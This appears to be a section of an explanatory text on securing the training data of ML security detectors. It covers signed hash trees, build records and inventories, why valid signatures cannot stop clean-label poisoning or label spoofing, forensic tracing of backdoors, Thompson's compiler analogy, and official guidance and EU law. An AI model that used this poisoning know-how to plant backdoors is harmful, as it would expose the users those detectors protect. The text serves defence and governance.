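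One signature can cover a training set of millions of files. The vendor hashes each file, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, is left. It then signs the root. Changing, adding or removing any file changes the root. For 20 million files, the pairing takes 25 rounds, and the vendor can later prove that a particular file was in the set by revealing about 25 hashes, without handing over the other files, which it may have no right to share.

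Including the hash of the previous entry in each new one can protect a log's history in a similar way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to training data, in guidance written jointly with US, British and New Zealand agencies. Someone outside the data team should keep a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise whoever holds the signing key could rewrite the whole log.

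Two other records come from ordinary software development. A build record lists the inputs, tools and settings used to produce a program. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the libraries and other parts in the program.

### The records for one detector

Suppose a vendor trains a detector made of decision trees on 20 million files from a public feed. It could keep five records and check each one before going on to the next step:

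| Record | What it contains | Who signs it | Attack it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake log | Each file's hash, the account that sent it, the time and every engine's verdict | The collection server | Someone changes files or verdicts in the vendor's storage |
| Dataset list | The chosen files' root hash, their labels and the labelling rule | The data team | Someone swaps files or flips labels before training |
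| Component inventory | The version and hash of each library, including the feature extractor | The engineer who approves libraries | Someone replaces an approved library with an altered copy |
| Build record | Hashes of the data, code and finished model, plus the settings and random seed | The build server, with a key that engineers cannot use | An employee adds training files or substitutes another model |
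| Release signature | The hash of the whole package, including the threshold, settings and scripts | The release manager | Someone alters the update on its way to customers |

The release signature has to cover the whole package because a model's output can be changed without touching the weights, as Arif and colleagues showed. The inventory doesn't protect against a library that was already malicious when the engineer approved it, such as Rahaman and colleagues' extension, but the vendor could use it to identify which products to withdraw once someone discovered the problem.

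The build record is reliable only if the build server is secure, since an intruder who controls the server can sign a false record. For a small detector, a second team can repeat the training from the recorded data, settings and seed, and check that the new model has the same hash. This is harder for large neural networks because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences slightly change the weights. A proof of correct training, where producing one is practical, would make repeating the run unnecessary.

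### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the signer was honest, careful or well informed. For example, the stranger who published the triage model that ignored Alice's alerts could have given it a valid signature.

Suppose an attacker submits harmless programs that carry a trigger. The intake log records where they came from, the dataset list labels them benign, the build server trains the detector as instructed, and the release manager signs the result. Every record is accurate and every check succeeds, but if there are enough of these programs, the detector has a backdoor. Label spoofing passes the same checks, because the log accurately records the engines' mistaken verdicts.

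Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use malware feeds to illustrate how clean-label poisoning could realistically happen. They also mention an incident reported by MITRE in which someone uploaded many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that detectors would misclassify the family. Their summary is too short to show how much harm this did. Hashes would only have confirmed that each sample was the file the attacker had sent.

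The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. It says they cannot establish on their own whether the content is true. It also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign that certificate for a feed that contains undiscovered poisoned data.

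### What records make possible after an attack

Records are more useful once someone suspects an attack. Suppose an analyst finds that a detector passes any malware with a certain pattern. The vendor can then:

1. search the training files labelled benign for the pattern;
2. look up which accounts sent those files, and what else the accounts sent;
3. find every released detector that learned from any of these files;
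4. retrain without them, keeping the code, settings and seed the same.

If the retrained detector catches the malware, the removed files probably caused the original detector to miss it. The vendor should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because verdicts on files that score near the threshold can change by chance. If the detector uses Deep Partition Aggregation, the vendor only has to retrain the sub-models whose groups contained the suspect files.

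When the planted files share no obvious pattern, the vendor may still be able to find them through "poison forensics", which Vassilev and colleagues describe as tracing an attack detected in use back to the malicious training samples. Searching for a pattern and tracing an attack both require the vendor to keep the files, or at least their feature vectors. A hash can confirm that a known file was in the training set, but the vendor can't search it for patterns.

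The vendor can also use the intake log to limit each source's influence, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. In the earlier estimate, a backdoor for one malware family took 20,000 planted files in a training set of 20 million. If the vendor used at most 100 files from any account, the attacker would need at least 200 accounts. But an attacker can buy or create accounts, and the 100 near-copies used to spoof one program's label would still fit within the limit. The vendor can't enforce such a limit if the feed hides its users' identities.

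Responsibility is easier to establish inside a company than outside it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, which would link a changed label to one employee's key. That employee might still be innocent if someone stole the key. For a public feed, the records may lead only to an anonymous account. The antivirus companies that met in Berlin in 2013 could not identify who had sent the doctored files.

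### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument about inherited trust in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, concluding that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Thompson described one that secretly added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code for both tricks. He could then remove that code from the compiler's source, and every later version would still contain the tricks.

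For a learned classifier, the training data and code correspond to the source code, the training software to the compiler, and the weights to the compiled program. Rahaman and colleagues' extension fits this comparison well, because it was a training tool that secretly planted a backdoor, which would remain after the tool was removed.

The comparison with Thompson's compiler fails for ordinary data poisoning. His source code was clean and his compiler was compromised, whereas a vendor with a poisoned feed has sound tools and bad data. Replacing the tools would not help, and inspecting the data would not help much, because each planted program may be harmless and correctly labelled.

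Thompson's backdoor also survives because each compiler builds the next one. A detector trained from scratch on clean data with uncompromised tools inherits nothing from its predecessor. The comparison between compilers and detectors is closer when one model helps train a later one, as when a traffic detector determines which traffic counts as normal, or when antivirus engines label files for other companies' detectors.

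The best-known remedy for Thompson's attack does not work well for learned classifiers. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final output should match it bit for bit. But two unrelated learning libraries normally produce different models from the same data, so a mismatch does not show tampering. If the data are poisoned, both models may learn the same backdoor.

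A model is also harder to inspect than a compiler. An expert can work out what each of a compiler's machine instructions does, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to find vulnerabilities in a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. However, a poisoner can only influence what the model learns, whereas Thompson could specify exactly what his backdoor would do.

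### What official guidance recommends

The US standards institute NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and lists the March 2025 edition as current, with a notice of one error to be corrected. The taxonomy is voluntary and states that it creates no legal requirement. It defines the main kinds of attack, describes defences, and discusses malware classifiers, spam filters and intrusion detectors. Its suggestions include access controls, data cleaning, and records of a dataset's origin and integrity. It calls the design of models that withstand poisoning through suppliers "a critical open problem".

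The 2025 joint guidance is also only advice. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance has no separate rules for security products, though a security team could apply it to a detector. It recommends checking the training database's certificate before each run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

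Some of its advice suits security classifiers poorly. It tells organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible, but a malware detector has to learn from files that criminals wrote. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data had little effect on a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. It also says that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural drift, and abrupt changes from an attack. An operator who relied on that rule could mistake Rubinstein and colleagues' gradual poisoning for drift.

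Agencies from eight countries issued further guidance in March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists the US National Security Agency and its Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean counterparts among the partners. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. Under this guidance, each organisation decides which measures to prioritise.

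### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation 2024/1689*, will legally require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components (backdoored downloads) and inputs designed to cause mistakes (evasion). The article does not prescribe signatures, a particular filter or a maximum poisoning rate.

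*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, so providers still have no agreed test of which measures against poisoning are enough.

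Most security classifiers fall outside Article 15, because neither annex lists malware detection or spam filtering. The most likely exception would be a detector that protects critical infrastructure, where AI "safety components" count as high-risk. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, which could arguably include an intrusion detector at a power station. But the act's introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify, though that text only guides the interpretation of the binding articles.

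Article 15 may still affect security vendors through their customers. A company that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and services on the information and technical access it needs to comply. A vendor whose guardrail is part of such a system could therefore have to explain how it trained the guardrail. The European Union exempts most tools published under free and open-source licences from this rule, but not general-purpose AI models.

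Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers security products more directly. It lists antivirus software and intrusion detection systems among the "important" products that face stricter assessment. As adopted, most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess their products' cybersecurity risks, which for a learned detector could reasonably include poisoning. It also requires an inventory of at least the main software components. This would cover a library such as LightGBM, but it need not cover any of the files the detector learned from.
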